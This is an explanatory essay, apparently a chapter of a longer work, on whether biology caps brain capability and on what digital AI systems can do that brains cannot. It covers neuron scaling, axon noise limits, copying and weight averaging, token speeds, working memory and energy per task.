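Evolution may have been unable to produce a far more capable brain even if one would have been useful, because it can get stuck when the small steps towards an improvement do harm. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with the appendix. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix seems to be more prone to infection. Genes that shrink it a little would therefore do harm, so the organ persists even though removing it completely might be an improvement. Biologists call this a local optimum. Engineers can plan backwards from a goal and make many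 changes at once, so they don't need a working product at every stage. They can also use materials that no organism makes. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is silicon chips, which evolution probably couldn't have added to a brain even if they would have been useful there.

They add that evolution's inability to make something explains the lack of far more capable brains only if evolution couldn't have got the same result by other means. The lack of silicon in animals, for example, isn't an explanation if better neurons or wiring would have worked as well. Whether they would have depends on how close neurons already are to their physical limits.

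Engineers still have to pay for electricity and hardware, and they have to find a design that works. Evolution searched for one over hundreds of millions of years and across enormous populations. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that evolution often achieved with primitive means what people can't do with the best technology available.

### Whether greater intelligence is achievable and useful

Answering the evolutionary optimality challenge removes a reason to expect failure but, as Bostrom and Sandberg say, doesn't guarantee success. The same is true of the niche argument, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that minds far above the human level are achievable. If they aren't, no animal will have one. If they are, the niche argument still makes it likely, say 95%, that no animal has one. Observing that none does then lowers the chance that such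 minds are achievable from 50% to about 49%. Without the niche argument, the probability of finding no such animals if such minds are achievable might have been only 50%, and the same observation would have lowered the chance to 33%. So the niche argument can answer an objection to the forecast, but it can't raise the probability above what other evidence supports.

Biology provides evidence that a system as capable as a human can be built. Shulman argues that the brain is a physical object that processes information, and that evolution produced it by blind search, so building something equivalent can't be harder than repeating that search. He acknowledges that evolution may have been lucky on Earth and failed on many other planets. Biology also offers no example beyond the most capable people who have lived, so evidence for anything more capable has to come from physics, computer science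 and the machines themselves.

A company will pay for more computing capability only while the extra income exceeds the extra cost, much as selection favours a more capable brain only while its benefits to the animal outweigh its burdens. But a modern economy contains far more kinds of mental work than foraging does, and Shulman notes that jobs such as software engineering depend much more on thinking than on a strong body. That is good reason to expect the returns to capability to hold up for longer, though not in every task. If a system already books the right train, for example, more capability won't improve the booking.

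## How close are neurons to their physical limits?

Even if some niche favoured a brain ten times as powerful as a human one, evolution would still have to build it from neurons. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals along a thin fibre, the axon, as brief electrical pulses called spikes. The axon passes these signals to other neurons at contacts called synapses. A brain could improve by having more neurons, packing them more densely, sending signals faster or giving each neuron more connections. Each change has drawbacks and often makes another harder.

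### More neurons

Some kinds of animals need more brain mass than others for the same number of neurons. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) describes a comparison by the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice the neurons. When a rodent brain doubles in mass, it gains only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons get larger. If these patterns held at every brain size, a primate would need ten times as much brain mass for ten times the neurons, and a rodent about thirty times as much.

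The same article estimates that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh 45 kg. This assumes that humans have 100 billion neurons, an old figure that Hofman (2014) also uses in *Evolution of the human brain*. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion in 2009, though in only four brains, all from men. With 86 billion neurons, the rodent brain would weigh about 36 kg, still far too heavy for a rodent.

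Brain size alone is therefore a poor guide. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, yet the cow is no cleverer. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) found that hoofed mammals such as cattle have a highly folded cortex with few neurons. People have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which is what the primate rule predicts for a brain of human size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* explains that some groups of mammals still share what were probably the ancestral rules, while others diverged from them. So the rodents' rule isn't a law of physics, and evolution has reduced the brain tissue needed per neuron at least once.

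By the primate rule, a brain with ten times the human number of neurons would weigh about 14 kg. Evolving a larger body may not help much in reaching that size. Biologists have traditionally described brain mass as rising with body mass to the power ¾, so that a muskrat, with 16 times the body mass of a mouse, has eight times the brain mass. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) shows that no single power fits, because the power falls as mammals get larger. It also finds a trend towards larger brains over time in only three orders of mammals. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extends the analysis to 4,679 species in seven classes of animals, from bees to blue whales, and finds the same curve almost everywhere. A physical limit on large brains could produce such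 a curve, but so could large animals having little use for more brain.

### More connections

Extra neurons are of little use if they can't communicate. If every one of $U$ units has its own line to every other, the number of lines is

$$C=U(U-1),$$

so ten times the units need about a hundred times the lines. Brains don't attempt this. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, put the chance of a direct connection at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same column of cortex, a millimetre across, and one in a million for neurons far apart.

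Even this sparse wiring takes up a growing share of the brain. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and local axons. White matter consists of the long axons between distant areas. Roughly speaking, the number of long axons rises in proportion to the volume of grey matter, $G$, and their average length rises with the width of the brain, or $G^{1/3}$. If the axons stay equally thick, the volume of white matter, $W$, grows as

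$$W\propto G\times G^{1/3}=G^{4/3}.$$

The cortex also thickens slightly in larger brains, so the surface that the long axons serve grows a little more slowly than the volume. This lowers the exponent to about 1.23, which matches the value measured across 59 mammal species.

*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports that white matter makes up about a third of the cerebrum in small primates and 48% in people. If white matter grows as grey matter to the power of 1.23, a human cerebrum with ten times the grey matter would have 17 times the white matter. It would be about 13 times its current size and 61% white matter. White matter grows much faster in rodents, roughly with the square of the number of neurons in the cortex, according to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*. Ten times the neurons would therefore bring about a hundred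 times the white matter.

*Scaling Principles* found that, despite this extra wiring, overall connectedness falls as primate brains get larger, particularly over long distances, and signals take more indirect routes. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues in the *Scientific American* article that the many specialised areas of large brains are largely a way of coping with this problem, rather than a sign of intelligence. In these areas, neurons that do similar work sit close together, so fewer signals have to travel far.

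The same article describes two studies suggesting that the few long connections matter a great deal. In one, people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In the other, which had only 29 participants, those with more direct communication between brain areas had better working memory. Correlations in such small groups can't show that the wiring caused the difference, but they make it less likely that a larger brain could drop long connections to save space without any loss.

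### Faster signals

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. In an elephant, they take more than 100 times as long as in a honeybee. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says in *Scientific American* that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster. A spike travels because current flows forward inside the axon and charges the next stretch of membrane until it fires too. Doubling the width gives the current four times the cross-section to flow through, but also twice as much membrane to charge. In a bare axon, the two effects together make speed rise with the square root of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the speed by about 1.41. Energy use doubles because each spike lets about twice as many charged atoms through the larger membrane, and the cell has to use energy to pump them out again.

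*Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function* explains that speed rises in direct proportion to width in axons coated with myelin, a fatty insulation. Doubling the width of such an axon therefore about doubles its speed, instead of raising it by 40%. The main drawback is then the space that wider axons take up. To carry signals ten times as fast, a myelinated axon must be ten times as wide and fill 100 times the volume, while an axon without myelin would have to be 100 times as wide and fill 10,000 times the volume.

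Hofman reports that the white matter of large brains contains more large myelinated axons, which carry signals faster and with less energy, and that the fastest signals cross the cortex in one to five milliseconds. But *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that only a few axons become much thicker in species with larger brains, while many stay thin. Thickening them all would make the brain larger still, so signals would have to travel farther.

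Neurons could also fire more often. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that the energy supply of the human cortex allows each neuron less than one spike a second on average, compared with about five in a rat. Signalling takes more than three-quarters of the energy that grey matter uses, so ten times the signalling would need nearly eight times the energy. These figures may be too pessimistic. Akst's *Neurons don't waste energy* reports a later finding that axons in the rat hippocampus use only a third of the energy per spike that researchers had assumed. If human axons are equally efficient, the cortex could produce roughly half as many spikes again on the same energy, still far short of ten times as many. Firing faster also favours thicker axons. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* found that in the optic nerve of mice, signals weakened in thin axons during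 rapid firing because sodium built up inside them, while thick axons held up better.

### Denser packing, and how thin an axon can be

Packing neurons more tightly would shorten the distances signals travel without thickening axons, but cortex is already very dense. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, 100 million synapses and four kilometres of axon. The axons average 300 nanometres across, and making them thinner would be an obvious way to save space.

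The way an axon produces a spike limits how thin it can be. Its membrane contains ion channels, protein pores that open or close depending on the voltage across the membrane. When sodium channels open, sodium flows in and raises the voltage, which opens neighbouring channels, and the spike moves along the axon. The channels are so small that heat alone can open or close them, so occasionally one opens when no signal has arrived. In a thick axon this does no harm, because the current from one channel drains away along the inside before it can raise the voltage much.

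In a thin axon, the current drains away less easily because halving the width quadruples the resistance along the inside. More of the charge therefore stays near the open channel, where there is also less membrane to charge. If the channel stays open long enough, it raises the voltage enough to open its neighbours, which start a full spike that travels down the axon. The receiving neuron responds to this spike as it would to a real one. In simulations, Faisal and Laughlin (2002, *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*) found that a single channel can do this in axons narrower than about 100 nanometres, which then produce more than five spurious spikes a second.

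Faisal, White and Laughlin refined the calculation in 2005 with better data on channels. Their critical diameters were 150 nanometres for a mammalian axon and 200 for a squid's, according to BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. They set the threshold at about one spurious spike every 50 seconds, according to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, which is noticeable but doesn't yet obscure the signal. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) put the diameter at which communication breaks down at 80 to 100 nanometres.

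| Diameter of a bare axon | What the simulations show | Real axons of about this width |
|---|---|---|
| Above 500 nm | Reliable signalling | |
| 300 nm | Spike timing varies | Average local branch in the cortex |
| 200 nm | About one spurious spike a second | Average parallel fibre in the cerebellum |
| 80–100 nm | Spurious spikes begin to disrupt communication | The thinnest pain fibres, at about 100 nm |

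Laughlin told *Scientific American* that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres, but his papers put the limit at about half that width. Real axons seem to stay above the lower limit. Few are thinner than 100 nanometres, although *The Axon-Myelin Unit in Development and Degenerative Disease* mentions some in mice. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that local axons in the cortex are 200 to 300 nanometres wide regardless of brain size.

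Axons lose precision well before they fail. In the 2007 simulations, spikes travelling along a 200-nanometre axon became less regular in their timing, and after two millimetres each carried 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. In *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, Neishabouri and Faisal (2014) calculate that noise in axons of this width could account for half of the variation in synaptic responses in the cerebellum. All these results come from simulations, because recording from inside such thin fibres is very hard. Still, the basic effects appeared in models of both squid and rodent axons, and persisted when Faisal and Laughlin changed the models' main properties by up to half.

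A rough calculation shows that thinner wiring could bring little benefit. Axons and dendrites fill about 60% of grey matter. If they all shrank to a third of their present width, which would take the average axon to the noise limit, they would fill a ninth of their present volume. The same neurons would then fit into about 47% of the space, slightly more than doubling their density. Distances would shrink by about 22%, but signals in bare axons would travel about 42% more slowly, so the average delay would rise by about a third. This fits an analysis that Laughlin and Sejnowski describe, in which local delays are shortest when wiring fills 60% of the volume.

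Cell bodies can't shrink much either. According to *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, cell bodies less than five micrometres across would fire more than ten spurious spikes a second. They would also have too little room for the mitochondria that supply their energy.

### Better ion channels

If noisy channels set the limit, an animal could use more of them or evolve better ones. Suppose that a stretch of membrane has $N$ channels, each open with probability $p$. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the random variation in current, relative to the average current, as

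$$CV=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

With 100 channels that are each open half the time, the number open at any moment typically varies by 10% of the average. Reducing that variation to 5% takes 400 channels. Laughlin and Sejnowski point out that halving the noise this way also quadruples the current and therefore the energy used. They think this is why brains spread information over many unreliable neurons instead of a few precise ones.

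A better channel would have to detect voltage more accurately. In *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, Betancourt and Machta (2026) calculate how accurate any channel could be. A channel senses the charge of nearby ions, which arrive one at a time and move randomly, so it has to average over time to measure voltage reliably. They estimate that detecting a change of 10 millivolts, typical of a spike, takes at least 0.1 to 10 microseconds. Channels in the fastest axons must respond in about 10 microseconds, and researchers have measured single channels responding in about 100 microseconds. Betancourt and Machta conclude that real channels are within a factor of ten of the limit.

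That conclusion depends on the width of the channel's sensor. If it is one nanometre across, the limit is about eight microseconds, and real channels are close to it. If it is five nanometres across, the limit falls to about a third of a microsecond, which leaves much more room for improvement. Betancourt and Machta can't rule out that a different kind of sensor would do better. So the evidence that channels are near a physical limit is good but not conclusive.

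### A ceiling or diminishing returns

Hofman concludes that human brains have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. His argument is about space. He extends the trends in living primates to larger brains and calculates how much room the cortex and its wiring leave for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brainstem. That room is greatest in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain. It then shrinks until none is left at about 8,750 cubic centimetres, and a human brain scaled up ten times would be well past that point. He doesn't think heat or energy is the obstacle, and cites an analysis by Cochrane and colleagues in which neither limits the brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

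Other calculations put the best brain size in a similar range. One, based on how many fibres can get in and out of the folds of the cortex, gives 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane and colleagues modelled conduction speed and connections, and put the best size at about twice the present volume. They estimated that human brains are already within 20 to 30% of the best possible processing ability, so a brain of the best size would process only about 25 to 43% more than ours. Hofman's graph puts humans at about two-thirds of the maximum, which would allow a gain of about 50%.

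These numbers are less solid than their agreement suggests. Hofman treats the room left for the rest of the brain as a measure of processing power, which is a large assumption, and no living primate has a brain close to 3,500 cubic centimetres on which to test it. Elephant brains weigh about five kilograms, so brains above 3,500 cubic centimetres can work, but elephant brains follow different scaling rules from those of primates. Hofman also assumes that the brain's basic design stays the same, though he grants that new structures or greater specialisation could evolve.

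Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit. He told *Scientific American* that enlarging or improving a brain becomes "less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it". His view fits the evidence better than a hard limit does because, apart from the minimum width of an axon, the drawbacks of adding neurons increase steadily, with no point at which the next neuron becomes impossible. Still, whether a 14 kg brain is impossible or just far too great a burden, an animal is very unlikely to become ten times more capable by growing more of the same tissue.

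A better arrangement of neurons might achieve more. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic circuits for vision, smell and memory in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals. The *Scientific American* article cites this as evidence that the design may have little room left for improvement. But evolution modifies what already exists, so these animals could all have evolved a good design that isn't the best one. Human neurons may even have improved fairly recently. Neuroscience News' *A Striking Difference Between Neurons of Humans and Other Mammals* reports that they have fewer ion channels than expected from the pattern in other mammals, and the neuroscientist Mark Harnett suggests that this saves energy for other uses.

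Capability also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of neurons. People have only three times as many as gorillas, but no number of gorillas could design a bridge. Part of that difference comes from language and accumulated culture, and nobody knows how much comes from the way human neurons connect. We can use the calculations about axons, channels and wiring to set limits on the parts of a brain, but not to work out how much more capable a brain of the same size could be if it were organised differently.

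## What can a digital system do that no organism can?

What a brain learns is lost when the animal dies. A digital system stores what it has learned as numbers, and anyone with those numbers and enough hardware can run it again. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones: faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger working memory, exact copying, sharing of experience between copies, and the ability to move to another computer. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's 2014 list of ten, and *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys many of the same advantages. These lists describe what digital hardware allows in principle. Current systems do some of it and fall well short on the rest.

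### Copying what a system has learned

Copying a digital system means copying a file. A connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in about 13 minutes. The recipient still needs expensive hardware to run it, but doesn't have to teach it anything. A human child takes nine months to gestate and then, as Sotala points out, usually needs two or three decades before it can do productive work. When he wrote, raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 on average.

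The copy can include work in progress as well as the trained model. Partway through a job, a language model's state consists of its parameters and the text it has read and written so far. Copying both turns one instance that has spent a week on a project into two that can each continue from that point. Animals can't do this, because their offspring don't inherit what they have learned.

Copies don't always behave identically. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean article on whether AI copies really learn and share instantly, notes that the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the standard 64-bit format, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order, and a tiny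 difference can make a model choose a different word, after which the two outputs diverge.

This hardly matters for the forecast, since two copies that word an answer differently still have the same skills. They also have the same faults, which is a bigger problem. If a model misunderstands a point of tax law, ten copies of it probably will too, so asking all ten is much less useful than asking ten accountants.

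### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, centers his comparison of brains and machines on copying. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he calls digital models immortal because the same model can run on physically different machines and outlast any of them.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) traces this to the instruction set, which specifies the operations a processor performs. Two chips with quite different circuits can run the same program if both follow the same instruction set, so programmers can write for the instruction set and ignore the circuits.

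This separation requires energy and precise manufacturing, because a digital chip has to keep every 0 distinct from every 1. An analogue machine can do the same arithmetic with much less energy. The current through a component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, so one component can multiply two numbers, and currents that meet in a wire add together. A digital chip needs many transistors to do the same.

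No two analogue components are exactly alike, however. A learning procedure can adapt to the quirks of one machine, but the settings it finds are useless on any other. Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Brains work the same way, so even a perfect list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless to another person, whose neurons are connected differently. An analogue machine's knowledge can be passed on only by training another machine to mimic its outputs, a process that Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

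The contrast is probably a little overstated. Engineers might be able to measure the components of a trained analogue chip and calculate settings that make another chip behave in nearly the same way. That would be laborious and inexact, but much easier than training from scratch. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, a summary of a talk Hinton gave in June 2025, digital models survive the destruction of their hardware only if someone has stored the connection strengths.

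### Learning by averaging

Identical copies can also divide up the work of learning. Each copy reads different data and calculates how it would like to change its connection strengths, or *weights*. Then every copy makes the average change. If $w$ stands for the current weights and $\Delta_i$ for the change that copy $i$ proposes, the new weights for all $n$ copies are

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

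Hinton says in an interview excerpt (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*) that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits in this way. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, estimates that people can communicate at most about 60 bits a second by talking or reading. At that rate, a trillion bits would take about 530 years. Stellar Moments, a summary of one of Hinton's lectures, gives a more modest comparison, in which the copies share a billion bits and a person's sentence carries about a hundred.

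These ratios overstate the advantage because they compare the bits transmitted rather than the knowledge gained. A 1,000-word article contains at most about 10,000 bits, so a copy that reads it can't learn more than that from it, yet the copy's proposed change still takes up a trillion bits. Sending the article to the other copies would take far fewer bits, but averaging saves them the work of studying it. With 10,000 copies, each has to process only one ten-thousandth of the data and benefits from what the others learn from the rest.

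OhmyNews objects that the proposed changes can conflict. If one copy's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it, the average may leave it unchanged. This is less of a problem when all the copies take one small step from the same weights, because the average is then the same step a single copy would have taken after reading all the data, and that copy would have had to make the same compromise. The objection is stronger if the copies learn separately for a long time, because they may then store the same skill in different weights, and the average of the two may not work as well as either.

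Hinton has compared digital systems to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. The article's best point is that this fairly describes training but not the systems people use, because developers normally fix the weights before release. A chatbot seems to remember a user because software saves parts of earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads. Instances in use can also share notes, but each one has to read them.

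### How much a system learns from each experience

Hinton's argument also assumes that machines learn enough from each experience for sharing to put them ahead. Suppose a person can learn a job from 100 cases and a digital system needs 100,000. A thousand copies that each see 100 cases and pool what they learn would then only match the person. If only 100 cases exist, as might be true of a rare disease, more copies don't help.

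Current systems need a great deal of data. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of 20, while developers train large language models on trillions. Ten trillion words is about 70,000 times the person's total. That ratio is large enough to suggest that brains get more out of each word. It isn't a fair measure of learning efficiency, though, because the person also learns from sight and touch, and the model learns far more subjects and languages than any one person does.

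The difference may partly be that the brain has many connections and little experience, while the model has fewer connections and much more experience. Stellar Moments reports Hinton's estimate that GPT-5 has about 1% as many connections as a human brain, yet knows thousands of times more. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, speculates that brains learn with a lot of randomness and far more connections than they seem to need. This would help them generalise from few examples, but they would memorise little. If that is right, a network trained in a similar way might need less data.

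Hinton also expects models to need less new data because, he argues, they can reason from their beliefs to new conclusions and learn whenever a conclusion contradicts something else they believe (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). The game-playing program AlphaGo similarly began by imitating experts and overtook them after it began generating its own training data. This works best in games and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Elsewhere, a contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong but not which one, and finding out may take an experiment.

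The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton that language models are "interactive fiction", not beings, and that they memorise the internet, whereas people learn from lived experience. Most of this disagreement is about consciousness, but a system without any inner experience could still learn efficiently from its own mistakes.

Learning after release is a more definite weakness. According to Workday, Hinton told an audience in 2026 that current models lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly to store recent information and then fade, as some synapses do. The Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* also contrasts language models with a brain that learns continuously. Letting the weights change during use isn't enough, because learning something new can overwrite what the network knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

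Fast weights would also remove some of the advantages of digital systems. A server usually handles many users at once and saves time by reading each weight from memory once for all of them. If every conversation had its own weights, much of that saving would disappear. Copies of the model would also no longer be identical, so their changes would be harder to average.

### Why clock rates don't measure thinking speed

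AI Impacts estimates that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion clock cycles a second, ten million times as fast. The factor of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* is more cautious, but it includes only the transistor steps needed to represent a spike as it travels, not those needed to decide whether the neuron should fire.

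The trouble with both ratios is that a tick does much less than a thought. If a person takes a time $T$ over a thought, and a machine needs $k$ steps in sequence that each last a time $t$, the machine thinks faster by a factor of

$$\frac{T}{k\,t}.$$

The clock rate gives only $t$, the time per step. For most kinds of thought, nobody knows $k$, the number of sequential steps, which depends on the program as much as on the chip. Brains keep $k$ small by doing many things in parallel. AI Impacts estimates that anything a brain does in under a second, such as recognising a face, takes at most about a hundred sequential steps.

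Output speeds are a better guide because people can measure them. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second takes a millisecond to write each one, or two million ticks of a two-gigahertz clock. A neuron at its peak rate fires every five milliseconds, so the model writes only five tokens between firings, although the clock ticks ten million times.

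Moving data can take up much of that millisecond. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, at one byte each, and a chip can read five trillion bytes a second from its memory. Reading the parameters takes ten milliseconds, which limits the chip to 100 tokens a second for one user if it generates one token at a time. Using several chips or placing the memory closer to the circuits would raise that limit, but a faster clock wouldn't.

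Hardware makes a large difference to speed even when the model stays the same. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, reported in May 2025 that the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens a second on Cerebras machines and 1,038 on Nvidia's. Miller (2026), in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*, reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. That was 6.7 times as fast as the best provider using graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), says GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes more than 1,200 tokens a second. The fastest example is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the start-up Taalas built directly into a chip. It runs at 17,000 tokens a second, though Taalas also stored its parameters with much lower precision (Willison, 2026,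 *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

| Model and hardware | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Compared with typing 40 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, best GPU provider | about 146 | 6,600 | 160 times |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 44,000 | 1,100 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Nvidia | 1,038 | 47,000 | 1,200 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 54,000 | 1,400 times |
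| Llama 4 Maverick, Cerebras | 2,522 | 113,000 | 2,800 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 17,000 | 765,000 | 19,000 times |

(The last two columns assume three-quarters of a word per token.)

Models have an even larger lead in reading. They must write one token at a time, but they can process many input tokens at once. Genewein and colleagues say current models can take in several books in seconds. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs about seven hours for one 100,000-word book.

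These speeds exclude the time before the model begins to produce output, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, so they don't show how soon a finished answer arrives. Many models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At 1,000 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer take about 20 seconds. A person might need an hour to write an equally long and careful reply, so the model would be about 180 times as fast. Without the reasoning, it would finish in half a second and be 7,200 times as fast. It is therefore already easy for a model to produce text ten times as fast as a person, but harder to match the person's quality.

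Adding processors speeds up a single task only as far as the task can be split. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction $f$ of the work can run in parallel, $n$ processors speed it up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}.$$

If 90% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors can finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make it over ten times as fast. Sotala adds that extra processors can instead solve a larger version of the problem in the same time. For example, a system that can't finish a proof sooner could try a hundred approaches at once.

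### Memory, pausing and moving

People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory, according to AI Impacts. Some language models accept a million tokens at once, about 750,000 words. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a chunk can be as rich as a familiar chess position, and models don't always use the details they have access to. Still, a system that can consult a whole contract while writing each clause has an advantage over a lawyer who has to keep turning back.

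A larger working memory also takes time to use. In the standard design, a model compares every token with the ones before it, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured how long four models took to begin answering. For two GPT-5.6 models, each additional block of text added more delay than the last, while for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 the delay grew almost in proportion to the text. The delay evidently depends a good deal on how developers build and run the system.

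An operator can pause an instance by saving its state and switching off the machine, then resume the work a year later from the same point. The instance won't have forgotten anything, although its knowledge of the world will be a year out of date. An operator can also restore an instance to its state before a mistake. To compare two sets of instructions, an operator can start the same instance twice from the same state, which isn't possible with a person. Sotala imagines a digital mind testing changes to its own design on thousands of copies and deleting those that the changes harmed.

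A saved instance can also restart on another machine if that machine has enough memory and suitable software. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has run on Nvidia and Cerebras hardware, which use very different kinds of chip. Taalas's chip gives up this flexibility for speed. Its circuits can run only the model that the company built into them, though the model's parameters still exist elsewhere as a file.

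Signals between machines also travel much faster than those in a brain. Axons carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, whereas light travels at 300 million. AI Impacts calculates that for a signal to cross the system and return within ten milliseconds, a brain could be at most 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

### Energy per task

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts (13 by González-Forero's figure). A ten-kilowatt server uses as much power as 500 brains at 20 watts each. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital. Brains also have the advantage of storing information in synapses, where they use it, whereas digital chips spend energy moving parameters to and from memory.

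The server can still use less energy than a brain on a given piece of work, because it finishes sooner. If the ten-kilowatt server writes 1,000 tokens a second for one user, it uses ten joules per token, or 10,000 joules for a 750-word text of about 1,000 tokens. A person who spends two hours writing the same text uses 144,000 joules in the brain alone, about 14 times as much. But if the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, its total rises to 210,000 joules, about 1.5 times the brain's.

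These numbers are only an illustration. Serving many users at once would reduce the server's energy per token, while cooling would increase it. The rest of the person's body also uses energy. Still, the comparison shows that a machine can draw 500 times the power of a brain and use less energy on a task it does quickly. On a task that the machine does slowly or has to repeat many times, the brain may still use far less energy.

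Training uses additional energy, but copying spreads it across many workers. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. If a training run used 50 million kilowatt-hours, that would equal the energy used by about 14,000 brains over the same period. This would be very wasteful if the system replaced one worker, but reasonable if it did the work of 100,000.

### Does a narrow channel make people think more deeply?

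Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that fast communication can be a disadvantage. He defines an entity's *embodiment factor* as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. For a desktop computer in 2017, he used ten billion operations a second and a billion bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he used a very rough estimate of $10^{18}$ operations a second and about 100 bits a second, which gives $10^{16}$.

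People can therefore share only a tiny fraction of what goes on in their heads. Lawrence argues that they compensate by building detailed models of one another, so that a few words or a gesture can convey a lot. In his example, a woman whose mother is seriously ill hears her partner put the kettle on for her favourite hot drink and bursts into tears because she realises that he knows. Computers that can send each other everything need such models less. In a later version of the argument, summarised by Genewein and colleagues, Lawrence says that such systems might therefore never develop the coarse abstractions that people use to plan and communicate.

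The ratio shows that human communication is narrow, but it doesn't show that the narrowness produced human understanding. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain, although $10^{16}$ is so large that a thousandfold error wouldn't remove the contrast. A more serious difficulty is that language models have a bottleneck too, in their storage. Ten trillion words contain perhaps a hundred trillion bits, while a trillion one-byte parameters can hold at most eight trillion. A model of that size can't store all its training data, so it has to find patterns that each help it predict many sentences.

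Models also learn from human writing, which is already full of people's abstractions. Genewein and colleagues think this answers Lawrence at least in part, but they ask whether a model could form new concepts of its own. They imagine training a modern model on an equally large body of text containing only the science known before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. This seems right, though no single person from that time could have done so either.

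Lichtenberg reports that in 2026 an AI proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. The proof is evidence of an unusual ability to connect existing ideas, but it doesn't settle whether a digital system can invent an idea as new as calculus was.

### The nearest parallels in biology

Several of these properties have parallels in living things, but the parallels are looser for anything that involves learning.

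| Property | Nearest parallel | What the parallel lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Aphids that reproduce without mating | The young inherit genes but not experience |
| Sharing what one individual has acquired | Bacteria that exchange genes | The genes don't carry skills learned by a brain |
| Many individuals with a common purpose | Ant and honeybee colonies | Each worker has to learn for itself |
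| Pausing | Seeds, bacterial spores and dried tardigrades | Nothing can return them to an earlier state |
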